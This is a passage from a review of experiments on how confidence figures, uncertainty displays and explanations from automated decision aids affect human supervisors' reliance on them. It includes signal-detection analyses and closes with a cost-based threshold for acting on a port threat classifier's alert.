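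The pilots classified the most objects correctly with the third display and trusted it most. They took longer with either version of the aid than with text alone, and reported a slightly higher workload with the third display. Their confidence in their own decisions was about the same with all three. Many expected to decide better and faster after more training with the system.

No pilot saw the sensor values without a suggested class, so it is unclear whether explaining the suggestion helped the pilots judge it. Some may have classified the object from the graph and ignored the suggestion, in which case the result shows only that sensor data help people identify objects. Chan also repeats a caution from the original experiment that the third display contained much more information than the other two.

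The higher trust is hard to interpret too, since trust is useful only when the system is reliable. Helldin's thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, draws on tests in several domains and concludes that such displays can improve performance and how well people's trust matches the system's abilities, though they may increase time and workload.

### Showing how good the readings are

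In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), Riveiro and colleagues tested what happens when a display shows that sensor readings differ in quality. Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators worked on a simulated air defence problem. They had a few minutes to identify each object and decide how urgently it needed attention.

Both groups of operators saw sensor data, but only one group saw how uncertain the data were. On that group's display, the thickness of each plotted line showed how accurate the sensor values were. A semi-transparent circle marked the area where the object might be, and a number between 0 and 1 rated the quality of the object's track.

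The operators who saw the uncertainty needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. They also gave objects higher priorities and labelled more of them hostile or suspect. They took no longer, reported no more workload and were no more confident. The groups did not differ significantly in true positives, false negatives or false positives.

Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst case when safety is at stake and the data are uncertain. In the language of signal detection, the display would then have changed the operators' response bias without improving their sensitivity. (Whether that is a good policy depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

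The picture itself could also explain the result. A circle covers more of the map than a point, so it may reach into a protected zone that the point lies outside. An operator who reads the map literally would then find more objects suspicious without being more cautious. Operators may also have used "suspect" to record doubt about the data rather than a belief that the object was dangerous. And with only about eleven people in each group, one group may have contained more cautious people by chance.

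Researchers could separate some of these explanations by adding uncertainty to a reading that is irrelevant to whether an object is a threat. Operators who reason about the worst case should ignore the added uncertainty. If operators still call more objects hostile, seeing uncertainty is itself making them wary.

The experiment can't establish that the uncertainty display left accuracy unchanged. Each extra "hostile" label adds a true positive if the object is hostile and a false positive if it is harmless. If neither count changed significantly, the experiment was probably too small to show whether the extra labels went to hostile or harmless objects, unless most of them were "suspect" labels, which counted as neither.

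The choice of participants also matters. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian Defence Force's joint command, reports that uncertainty slows inexperienced users considerably but not experienced ones. It also reports that displays of uncertainty improved decisions on fairly easy tasks but not on harder ones. Designers can't simply ask users which display they want, because users don't reliably perform best with the display they prefer.

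### A separate verdict for each kind of evidence

Chan's own experiment comes closer to a fused classifier on a ship. Twenty-seven staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group had to identify vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect. A software agent recommended an answer based on an uncrewed aircraft's camera, radar and electronic support sensor, which picks up vessels' transmissions.

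The left half of the screen showed the ship's own radar picture. The lower right showed the selected vessel's AIS data, including its name, type and speed. The upper right showed the agent's recommendation, with a coloured light for each of three kinds of evidence: the vessel's appearance, its speed and course, and its transmissions. Green meant no threat, red meant a possible threat and yellow meant no information.

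Each participant used three versions of the agent's panel, in varying order. One had only the lights, another added a written reason for each light, and the fullest also added a written projection for each kind of evidence. Participants trained with feedback for about 45 minutes and then, without feedback, identified 20 vessels with each version. The agent correctly identified 14 of the 20.

The counts below are calculated from Chan's percentages. The last two columns omit the few cases in which participants rejected wrong advice but chose another wrong answer.

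| Agent's panel | Right advice accepted (of 378) | Wrong advice accepted (of 162) | Wrong advice corrected (of 162) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 317 (84%) | 23 (14%) | 134 (83%) |
| Lights and reasons | 354 (94%) | 35 (22%) | 123 (76%) |
| Lights, reasons and projections | 369 (98%) | 25 (15%) | 132 (81%) |

Participants identified 84 per cent of all vessels correctly with the lights and 93 per cent with the fullest panel. Nearly all the gain came from participants accepting correct advice that they had previously rejected. Disuse fell from 16 to 2 per cent, while misuse hardly differed between the first and last versions. Chan concludes that a more transparent agent may prevent people from trusting it too little but may not prevent them from trusting it too much.

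The design of the task helps explain this. The agent made all six mistakes because it lacked data from the ship's own radar and AIS. Its written reasons could describe only the evidence it had used, which may have looked entirely convincing. To catch a mistake, participants had to look at other parts of the screen. A line listing the sources the agent had not used might have prompted them to do so, but none of the three versions had one.

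With only six wrong recommendations per version, participants' individual scores varied widely. The study could easily have missed a real change of about ten percentage points in the share of wrong recommendations they corrected.

Chan reports that the fuller panels made participants more inclined to accept advice. The average response bias moved from −0.01 with the lights to −0.33 with reasons and −0.34 with projections. This sounds like a step towards misuse, but the right amount of bias depends on how often the agent is right. If all mistakes cost the same and rejecting wrong advice leads to the right answer, the best bias is

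$$c^{*} = -\frac{\ln(0.7/0.3)}{d'}$$

Average sensitivity was 1.99 with the lights and 2.66 with the fullest panel, so the best thresholds for accepting advice were −0.43 and −0.32. Participants were far too reluctant to accept advice when they saw only the lights, but their threshold was close to the best one when they saw the fullest panel.

People took an average of 33 seconds to correct wrong advice with either of the fuller panels, compared with 26 seconds with the lights. The time they took to accept right advice did not change significantly. Chan suggests that people may want a stronger argument before they overrule an agent that has given its reasons.

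All three panels included the lights, so the experiment doesn't measure the lights' effect. Its results also differ from those of Helldin, who, according to Chan, found that fuller displays improved performance whether the system was right or wrong. One possible reason is that Helldin's pilots saw sensor values and could draw their own conclusions, whereas Chan's participants read the agent's account of its evidence.

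### How many sensors, and how old the data

A display can also summarise the evidence without showing it. In an experiment that Fallon, Blaha and colleagues published in 2019, 16 people searched aerial images for a red circle in a simulated drone interface called COBALT. Before each search, they chose whether to get directions to the target from an automated assistant, which responded immediately but pointed the wrong way in 30 per cent of trials, or from a human "Commander", who was always right but took five seconds.

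To help participants choose, the screen showed how many sensors had detected the objective, how old the data were, or both. A typical text version was "Objective was detected by two sensors and data are 15 h old." A graphic version showed one circle for each sensor, bright for fresh data and dark for old data. The assistant failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor. Anyone who saw both facts and knew this rule could have avoided every failure.

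Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) built a computer model of how people make this choice. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, they report that its choices match the human data well. The model bases its choices on memories of earlier trials rather than on an explicit rule. Each memory records the facts on display, the choice and the outcome.

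1. Each memory has an activation, $A_i = \ln \sum_j t_j^{-0.5}$ plus some random noise, where the $t_j$ are the times since the model stored or used it. Recent and frequent experiences therefore count for more.
2. The model lowers a memory's score according to how much its facts differ from those on the screen.
3. It turns the scores into weights $P_i$ that add up to one, and predicts the search time as a weighted average of the remembered times, $V = \sum_i P_i V_i$.
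4. It does this for both the assistant and the Commander, and chooses whichever has the shorter predicted time.

Suppose the data are 26 hours old and the model has stored two trials with the assistant. In the first, the data were 22 hours old, the assistant was right and the search took 3 seconds. In the second, the data were 34 hours old, the assistant was wrong and the search took 15 seconds. If the first trial has a weight of 0.6 because its data are closer in age, and the second has a weight of 0.4, the predicted time is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 15, or 7.8 seconds. A search with the Commander takes about 8 seconds, so the model chooses the assistant, which is certain to fail. The model treats 26 hours as only slightly worse than 22, although the assistant's reliability changes abruptly at 24.

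The model's choices per 100 trials, calculated from the published averages, show what the second fact added.

| Facts displayed | Assistant chosen, right | Assistant chosen, wrong | Commander chosen, assistant wrong | Commander chosen, assistant right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 55 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| Number of sensors | 53 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Both | 67 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Perfect use of both | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

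With both facts, the model rarely chose to wait for the Commander when the assistant would have been right. But it still chose the assistant in half the trials where the assistant was wrong, about as often as with one fact. Chan's experiment showed much the same pattern, with less disuse and no less misuse, though this result comes from a model of people's choices.

Participants also rated the assistant's reliability, on average at about 75 per cent with one fact and 81 per cent with both, although the true figure was 70 per cent. Lebiere and colleagues regard their model's similar estimates as well calibrated because they roughly match how often the assistant was right when the model chose it, which is different from how often it was right overall. A user who avoids an assistant in its worst cases will see fewer of its failures and may then overestimate how well it would do in those cases.

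Lebiere and colleagues also used the model to predict what would happen if the display lost one of its two facts. The model used the remaining fact better if it had practised with both than if it had only ever seen one. When the model chose the Commander after practising with both, the assistant would have been wrong 65 per cent of the time if the display showed only the age of the data, and 74 per cent if it showed only the number of sensors. Without that practice, the figure was about 48 per cent. If people behave the same way, crews should train with the full display even if they may later have to work with part of it.

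In other simulations, an attacker disrupted the assistant, causing extra failures. These reduced the model's use of the assistant most when they came early, before the model had built up good experiences with it. Lebiere and colleagues write that the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability also fell, but in their published figures it is 81 to 83 per cent, slightly higher than without the attack. No published work has yet tested these predictions with people.

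### Carrying sensor error into the explanation

When a display shows each sensor's contribution to the result, an error in a sensor's reading makes its contribution uncertain too. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compared two ways of dealing with this. The study's system predicted a wine's quality, from 0 to 100, using five chemical readings. The readings for alcohol and "vinegar taint" were uncertain.

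The explanation program was LIME, whose simple model here is a weighted sum of the readings. If alcohol has a weight of 2 and its reading could be off by 1, its contribution could be off by 2. Wang and colleagues draw many possible readings, calculate the contribution for each, and print a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. They call this "showing" the uncertainty. One person they interviewed was confused because the ranges don't simply add up. Independent errors of ±3 and ±4 combine to ±5, because the square of the combined error is the sum of their squares.

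"Suppressing" changes the contributions themselves. The program fits the weights again with a penalty on uncertain readings:

$$\sum_x c(x)\,\bigl(f(x) - w^{\top}x\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_d (\sigma_d\, w_d)^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the system's output for a nearby case $x$, $c(x)$ gives closer cases more influence, and $w_d$ is the weight of reading $d$. $\sigma_d$ is the size of that reading's error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one example, alcohol's contribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3 and vinegar taint's shrank from −1.2 to −0.5. Some of the credit moved to readings without errors, such as sulphites, whose contribution rose from 0.9 to 1.4.

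The system that rates the wine still relies on the alcohol reading as much as before, but the explanation now understates this. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and describe a version that applies the penalty while training the system itself. In their experiment with users, though, they changed only the explanation.

The analysis covered 131 online workers, who decided whether to accept or reject borderline wines. Each worker used two of five versions of the display, judging 15 wines with each. The versions showed no explanation, ordinary contributions, contributions with error ranges, suppressed contributions, or suppressed contributions with error ranges. Workers with a suppressed version could switch to the original for comparison.

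| Contributions displayed | Correct decisions (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.6 |
| With error ranges | 12.0 |
| Suppressed | 13.9 |
| Suppressed, with error ranges | 13.6 |

Error ranges on the ordinary contributions slowed people from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine without improving their decisions. With suppression, people made more correct decisions, trusted the system more and found it more helpful.

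But Wang and colleagues deliberately chose only wines that the system rated on the correct side of the threshold, leaving its mistakes for later work. Someone who copied the system every time would have got all 15 right, so any display that made people follow it more closely would have raised the score. The result is therefore evidence that suppression reduces disuse, but the study couldn't measure its effect on misuse.

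Misuse is a reasonable worry. Suppose the port's classifier calls a boat a threat mainly because of a camera picture taken in fog. Because the error in the camera reading is large, a suppressed explanation would shift credit to the radar. The alert would then appear to rest on radar, which works well in fog, so the officer would have less reason to check the picture that caused it. Showing the error range, or both versions of the explanation side by side, would at least let the officer see that the camera contributed.

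Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, mostly students, while they used the displays. Two became more cautious and used the lowest value in the error range, much as Riveiro and colleagues believe their operators did. Another used the highest value and accepted a borderline wine because its score might be above 50. One interviewee thought vinegar taint should have raised a wine's score, so she used its error range of ±1.0 to justify adding a point. Another became less certain of the score after seeing the ranges for individual readings, although these ranges only broke down the uncertainty already on the screen.

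So people don't all respond to uncertainty by assuming the worst. The online workers also differed in how they responded to error ranges. Those who said they were comfortable with uncertainty stayed within about 2 points of the system's score on average, compared with 3.6 for the others.

### When two sources agree

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown trained supervisors how much each physical sensor contributed to a classifier's fused result. Most research on when people rely on AI advice uses online crowd workers, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records how operators change their decisions after seeing an explanation, but its alerts concern intrusions into drone systems, not the identity of an object. For wearable sensors, Rastogi and colleagues asked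 annotators which explanations they preferred, but not what they would do with them.

The closest recent experiment concerns used cars. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people online to judge the prices of cars with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Half of the participants saw only the combined advice. The other half also saw one assessment from the photographs and another from the specifications, as a late-fusion display might show separate verdicts from the camera and the radar. (Half of each group also received explanations in words.)

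People who could see the two separate assessments followed the combined advice more often when the assessments agreed. Seeing them made no difference to people's decisions when the assessments disagreed, and it did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75 per cent of the time whether its assessments agreed or not. This let them measure the persuasive effect of agreement by itself, but it also meant that people gained nothing from the sensible habit of trusting the system more when its assessments agreed. Suppose a radar and a camera each choose between "threat" and "harmless", are each right 80 per cent of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in 68 per cent of cases and be right in 94 per cent of those. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A supervisor who trusts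 agreement would do well with those sensors. The experiment shows that people use agreement as a cue, but not how much they would gain from it where it does predict accuracy.

The lack of response to disagreement is more worrying, because separate verdicts should be most useful when they conflict. Perhaps participants didn't know how to respond, since the display didn't show which verdict to believe or how often the combined advice was right in such cases.

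Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict itself. The port could try the second of these with its own records. If patrol boats have checked 50 alerts on which the radar and camera disagreed and found 30 to be right, the display could show that count beside the next such alert. The port would have to test whether officers then catch more of the wrong alerts.

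## Whether reasons help more than confidence

A confidence figure shows a supervisor how much to doubt an answer, but not where the mistake might be. Reasons could show where, if the supervisor can check them. Few experiments have varied both confidence and reasons. The decision aids they tested mostly recommended a vehicle or a manoeuvre, or made predictions from tabular data, so the results apply only partly to classifiers that combine data from several sensors.

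Many of these experiments use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. It sorts displays into three levels. Level 1 shows the system's goal and what it proposes, Level 2 adds the reasoning, and Level 3 adds the outcome the system predicts and how uncertain that prediction is. An experiment that compares Level 1 directly with Level 3 therefore adds reasons and uncertainty together, which makes it hard to tell which helped.

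### Two hundred missions

Tatasciore and colleagues separated the effects of reasons and confidence in a 2024 experiment. They asked 131 undergraduates to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and the screen showed how much each quality mattered. Conditions such as rain, shown on a map and in a list of messages, could change a vehicle's scores. An aid called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

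Each participant completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to each quality. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each quality, a graph of the scores it had calculated, and every condition it had included, with the amount added or subtracted for each. The aid's advice was wrong only when it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, so participants could find the cause of any wrong advice by comparing the graph with the map.

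Sixty-seven of the participants also saw a confidence label on each piece of advice. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. Both figures were accurate, and each label appeared on half the missions.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity | Response bias | Time per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
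| Basic, no label | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 11.9 s |
| Basic, with label | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 11.4 s |
| Fuller, no label | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 10.7 s |
| Fuller, with label | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 10.7 s |

The fuller display made people more accurate and faster. Tatasciore and colleagues measured effect sizes with partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation a factor explains, leaving aside the other factors. By convention, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The fuller display's effect was 0.34 on accepting correct advice, 0.16 on sensitivity, 0.18 on response bias and 0.09 on decision time. It also slightly reduced workload (0.07) and raised trust and perceived usability (0.05 each). Confidence labels made no significant overall difference to any of these measures.

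The fuller display raised correct choices from about 82 or 83 per 100 missions to about 86 or 87. The same people had been right 83 per cent of the time in 20 practice missions without the aid. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the aid helped little until people could see how it reached its results.

Yet they rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice, although the fuller display contained the information they needed to recognize it. Perhaps they used the graph mainly to save themselves some arithmetic. That would explain the faster decisions, but anyone who accepted the graph's scores without checking them would repeat the aid's mistakes.

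### A shift in bias without a gain in sensitivity

Participants did pay attention to the labels.

| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity | Response bias | Time per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 | 12.0 s |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 | 10.3 s |

The label had very large effects on response bias (0.47) and decision time (0.48), but no significant effect on sensitivity. A label can shift bias without changing sensitivity if participants accept advice that looks convincing enough, and the words "highly confident" lower their threshold for accepting it. They then accept more right advice but also more wrong advice, because the label hasn't changed how convincing either looks.

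The formula for sensitivity, $z(H) - z(F)$, shows the same thing in numbers. Between the two labels, the share of right advice accepted rises from 87 to 91 per cent, which moves $z(H)$ from 1.13 to 1.34. The share of wrong advice accepted rises from 26 to 36 per cent, which moves $z(F)$ from −0.64 to −0.36. Both values rise by a similar amount, so the distance between them hardly changes. (These group percentages give sensitivities of about 1.8 and 1.7, slightly below the averages of the individual scores in the table.)

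Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the labels had no overall effect because each appeared on half the missions and the two shifts cancelled out. But the labels were accurate, so shifting the threshold by the right amount should have brought a net gain. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best response bias is about −0.22 for advice that is right 60 per cent of the time and −1.22 for advice that is right 90 per cent of the time. Participants were almost exactly right about the doubtful advice but much too wary of the confident advice. They chose correctly on about 44 of every 50 "highly confident" missions, and would have got 45 right by accepting all the advice. Bartlett and McCarley also found, using coloured dots, that people shift their threshold too little.

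The labels also could not have helped much in this experiment, because at the participants' level of sensitivity even ideal use of them would have raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. Labels could help more in McGuirl and Sarter's icing simulator because, as Tatasciore and colleagues point out, low-confidence advice there was right only 25 per cent of the time. Rejecting all of that advice, as some pilots did, was a good rule for that aid.

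There was no sign that a "somewhat confident" label prompted people to check the aid's working more closely. With that label, participants rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice on the basic display and 75 per cent on the fuller one.

### Income predictions and Shapley bars

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), an earlier study, seems to show the opposite. It recruited 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight attributes of each person, such as age and occupation, and how common high incomes were among people with each attribute. They made a prediction, received information from a machine-learning model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's.

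The model was well calibrated, and half of the workers saw its confidence in the form "correct 8 times out of 10". When its confidence was above 80 per cent, these workers chose its answer more often than the other workers did. The others relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that showing the model's confidence helped people to calibrate their trust.

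The confidence figure did not make the workers' final answers significantly more accurate. Working alone, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Recognising that the model may be wrong improves accuracy only if the person has a better answer. Some workers knew a person's marital status when the model did not, but this did not change how much the confidence figure helped them. Marital status added little, since a model without it was almost as accurate as the full one.

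In a second experiment, nine other workers saw a chart of Shapley values, with one bar for each fact, instead of the confidence figure. The chart made no detectable difference to when they relied on the model, and their final answers were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared this group with two others of only nine people each, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

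The bars did indicate the model's confidence. If the bars for and against a high income nearly cancel out, the model is unsure. But people may have looked at the longest bar and asked whether it made sense. In two low-confidence examples that Zhang and colleagues show, the main reason for predicting a high income was marital status, which is a sensible reason whether or not the prediction is right.

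The port's evidence list could mislead an officer in the same way. For the boat with the fishing registration, the radar and camera lines both pointed strongly to a threat, but the other two lines cancelled them almost exactly, leaving a probability of 0.47. An officer who judged the alert by its strongest line would miss how close the decision was.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

The two experiments largely agree about confidence. In both, people relied more on high-confidence advice, but their final decisions were no better overall. Zhang and colleagues call the change in reliance better trust calibration, while Tatasciore and colleagues call it a shift in bias.

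The studies found different results for explanations, but they also tested different kinds of explanation. The Recommender's graph showed the steps of a calculation next to the data that went into it. A wrong recommendation always had a faulty step, and a person could find it and work out the right answer. The income model's bars had no faulty step to find. The eight facts were correct, and the model was often wrong simply because people with the same eight facts earn different amounts, so checking could not have revealed those errors.

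A fused classifier can make both kinds of mistake. If the port's system leaves out a transponder message that is visible elsewhere on the screen, an officer could find the error by looking there, as with the errors of the Recommender and of Chan's ship-identification agent. But if a trawler and a patrol boat look the same at long range, the situation is more like the income task, because an accurate account of what the camera contributed won't show which boat it is.

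The Recommender's display also described its calculation exactly, because the experimenters had designed both. A late-fusion rule that adds up decibans could give a supervisor a similarly exact explanation, but an attribution for a network that merges features may misdescribe what the network did. A heat map or a set of sensor percentages therefore may not provide the benefit that Tatasciore and colleagues found.

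### When the aid is usually right

People have less reason to check an aid that is rarely wrong. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) used a similar vehicle task in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* to test whether reasons would keep people checking. Their 193 participants each completed 120 missions. The aid was reliable on 65 per cent of missions for half the participants and on 90 per cent for the rest. Half of each group saw only the aid's final scores, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them.

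People using the less reliable aid did worse at accepting its correct advice, but only when they didn't see the calculations. People who saw the calculations also took 13.5 seconds per correct decision instead of 18, and reported a lower workload.

Gegoff and colleagues describe this as removing the extra disuse that comes with an unreliable aid. But they counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who chose the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless error in the scores was counted as having failed. The fuller display made such errors easier to see, so part of the improvement may have come from participants judging the information's accuracy better rather than accepting more good advice.

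Seeing the calculations did not reduce misuse, meaning acceptance of the aid's wrong recommendations. With the more reliable aid, people who saw the calculations rejected 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations, and people who did not see them rejected 67 per cent. With the less reliable aid, people who saw the calculations rejected 76 per cent. These percentages are imprecise because the more reliable aid can have recommended the wrong vehicle on at most 12 of the 120 missions.

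Gegoff and colleagues think that people checked the reliable aid's working less closely. But they acknowledge that people may have looked at it without understanding it, and they suggest tracking eye movements to find out. The answer matters because training can help someone who misreads a graph, but not someone who no longer looks at it.

### Steering away from a collision

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested reasons and confidence in separate experiments. Psychology students, advised by an aid called Caskade, steered a simulated ship away from another vessel. The students had learned that collision rules favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, but a left turn was sometimes safer.

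In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade took the collision rules into account, along with safety and efficiency. When it correctly recommended a left turn, they complied 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study whose aid had ignored the rules. Pharmer and colleagues credit the explanation, but the aid had changed too, and no group used the new aid without the explanation. Elsewhere they give the earlier study's compliance with left-turn advice as 63 per cent, which would mean no improvement. Their conclusions about safety also conflict, because they report an improvement when discussing the first experiment but none in the final discussion.

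The second experiment is a better test because it assigned 56 students to see Caskade's advice either with or without a confidence figure. Students who saw the figure followed 75 per cent of Caskade's turn recommendations and 61 per cent of the wrong ones, while the others followed 72 per cent and 51 per cent. Neither difference was significant, and the figure didn't affect safety or trust.

The confidence figure was a poor guide to the aid's accuracy. It ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, while the advice was right in 7 of 12 hard cases, 8 of 11 medium ones and all 9 easy ones. A student who saw "78 per cent" could not have known that advice with such a figure was never wrong. The figure also depended on how close the two ships would come if neither turned, which students could partly judge from the screen. Overall, students followed 81 per cent of the advice in easy cases and 64 per cent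 in hard ones. A confidence figure may add little when it mostly reflects something the supervisor can already see.

### What the reviews combine

Reviews of this research are mostly favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two narrative reviews and a meta-analysis as evidence that transparency can improve how accurately people use automation without slowing them down or adding to their workload. They also cite studies with experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, which generally found better performance. In many of these studies, though, the experts monitored automation and stepped in when necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting individual recommendations.

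The 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency also makes people depend more on automation. It can't show whether reasons help more than confidence, because its definition of transparency includes raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm. Pharmer and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as large in one passage and as small to medium in another, so its size is unclear from their paper.

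However, in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also with uncrewed vehicles, more transparency led people to accept more wrong advice and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. Two earlier experiments by Tatasciore's group had found both better sensitivity and a stronger tendency to agree. More agreement can be an improvement, though, as in Chan's experiment. In the 200-mission experiment, participants' response bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39, but the best value with the fuller display was about −0.51, so they were still slightly too reluctant to accept advice.

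### Explanations that point to evidence

An explanation may be easier to check if it points to a particular piece of evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence figure and a written explanation, before giving a final answer.

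One question was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87 per cent. The first used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake that anyone could find by reading its explanation. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen, which was correct.

Confidence was generally a poor way to choose between conflicting answers. When teams relied on it, they were right only 52 per cent of the time. Different developers had built the systems, so an answer with 93 per cent confidence from one system was not necessarily more likely to be right than an answer with 87 per cent from another. Scores for different sensors can be hard to compare for the same reason.

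Teams were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues examined 57 features of the explanations. Coherent reasoning was a good sign that an answer was correct, but players responded more to surface features, such as quotations and wording similar to the question's. Only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

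The study was observational, so it doesn't establish that citing clues caused the better decisions. Systems may have cited more clues on easier questions, for example. Explanations also seem to have had little influence overall. According to a researcher who watched the recordings, when a team changed its answer, the deciding factor was agreement between answers in 55 per cent of cases, the players' own knowledge in 35 per cent, an explanation in 4 per cent and a confidence figure in 2 per cent. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

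*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues with broadly similar results. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. For a ship classifier, the nearest equivalent of a source is probably the camera frame or stretch of radar track that each reason is based on, though this would only help if the officer had time to open it.

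### Explanations in conversation

Supervisors could also ask for reasons in ordinary language. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a classifier that combines network and flight data to detect attacks on drones. Fifty-seven people with some experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts, 14 of which the classifier had judged correctly. One group saw only the classifier's verdicts. A second group also had a dashboard with Shapley values, the changes that would reverse a verdict, and a tool for testing different inputs. A third could ask a language model about the same information.

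Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose alerts on which the classifier's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Participants therefore had to rely on the explanations, and the experiment can't show how well they would have done with a calibrated confidence figure.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the classifier | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the classifier's right one | 35% | 50% | 48% |
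| Kept a right answer when the classifier was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answer correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but someone who accepted every verdict from the classifier would have been right 70 per cent of the time. The dashboard group did only slightly better than that, and the conversation group hardly better. Participants seem to have gained mainly by agreeing more often with the classifier, which was usually right. In doing so, they gave up many correct answers of their own.

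The conversation group rated its explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 compared with 3.90), but kept fewer of its correct answers (11 per cent compared with 29). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made people less inclined to inspect the evidence. That is plausible, but the gap could be due to chance, because each group had about 19 people and individuals differed widely. The published significance tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't establish a difference between the two kinds of explanation. The drop from 57 per cent in the group without explanations is much clearer.

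A larger experiment gives the idea more support. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, with help from an AI system. People relied too much on the system with both a dashboard and a conversational interface, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that interactive explanations make people feel they understand a system better than they do.

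People may not rely on such tools in the way they say they do. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants generally found a chatbot more useful than a dashboard but had no more confidence in it, because its answers were easy to get and hard to inspect. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) reports that people were more willing to rely on a chatbot if they could check its output against another source. Both findings concern opinions and intentions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues recorded decisions.

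Nguyen and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and think before they accept an answer. A common way is to have people commit to their own judgement first. Participants in the drone experiment recorded a judgement before they saw any explanation, but many still abandoned correct judgements.

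## From a probability to a decision with unequal costs

Most of the experiments described so far counted accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice as equally bad. In real supervision, one of these mistakes is usually much worse, so a probability of 0.75 can justify acting in one job and waiting in another.

### The decision threshold

Suppose officers at the port can either fire on an approaching boat or hold fire. Let $p$ be the probability that the boat is a threat, $C_F$ the cost of a false action (firing on a harmless boat) and $C_M$ the cost of a miss (letting a threat through). If right decisions cost nothing, firing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$ and holding fire has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Firing costs less when

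$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Suppose the harbour has barriers that limit what an attacker can do, and the officials rate a false action four times as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The table sets the cost of a miss at 1 and applies the rule to the boat from the evidence list, first with independent sensors and then with a radar and camera that share a cue.

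| | Probability of a threat | Expected cost of firing | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | 0.889 | 0.44 | 0.89 | Fire |
| Shared cue | 0.727 | 1.09 | 0.73 | Wait |

The label is "threat" in both rows, but an explanation that reveals the shared cue changes what the officer should do. This happens only when a false action is between 2.67 and 8 times as bad as a miss. Below that range the officer should fire in both cases, and above it in neither.

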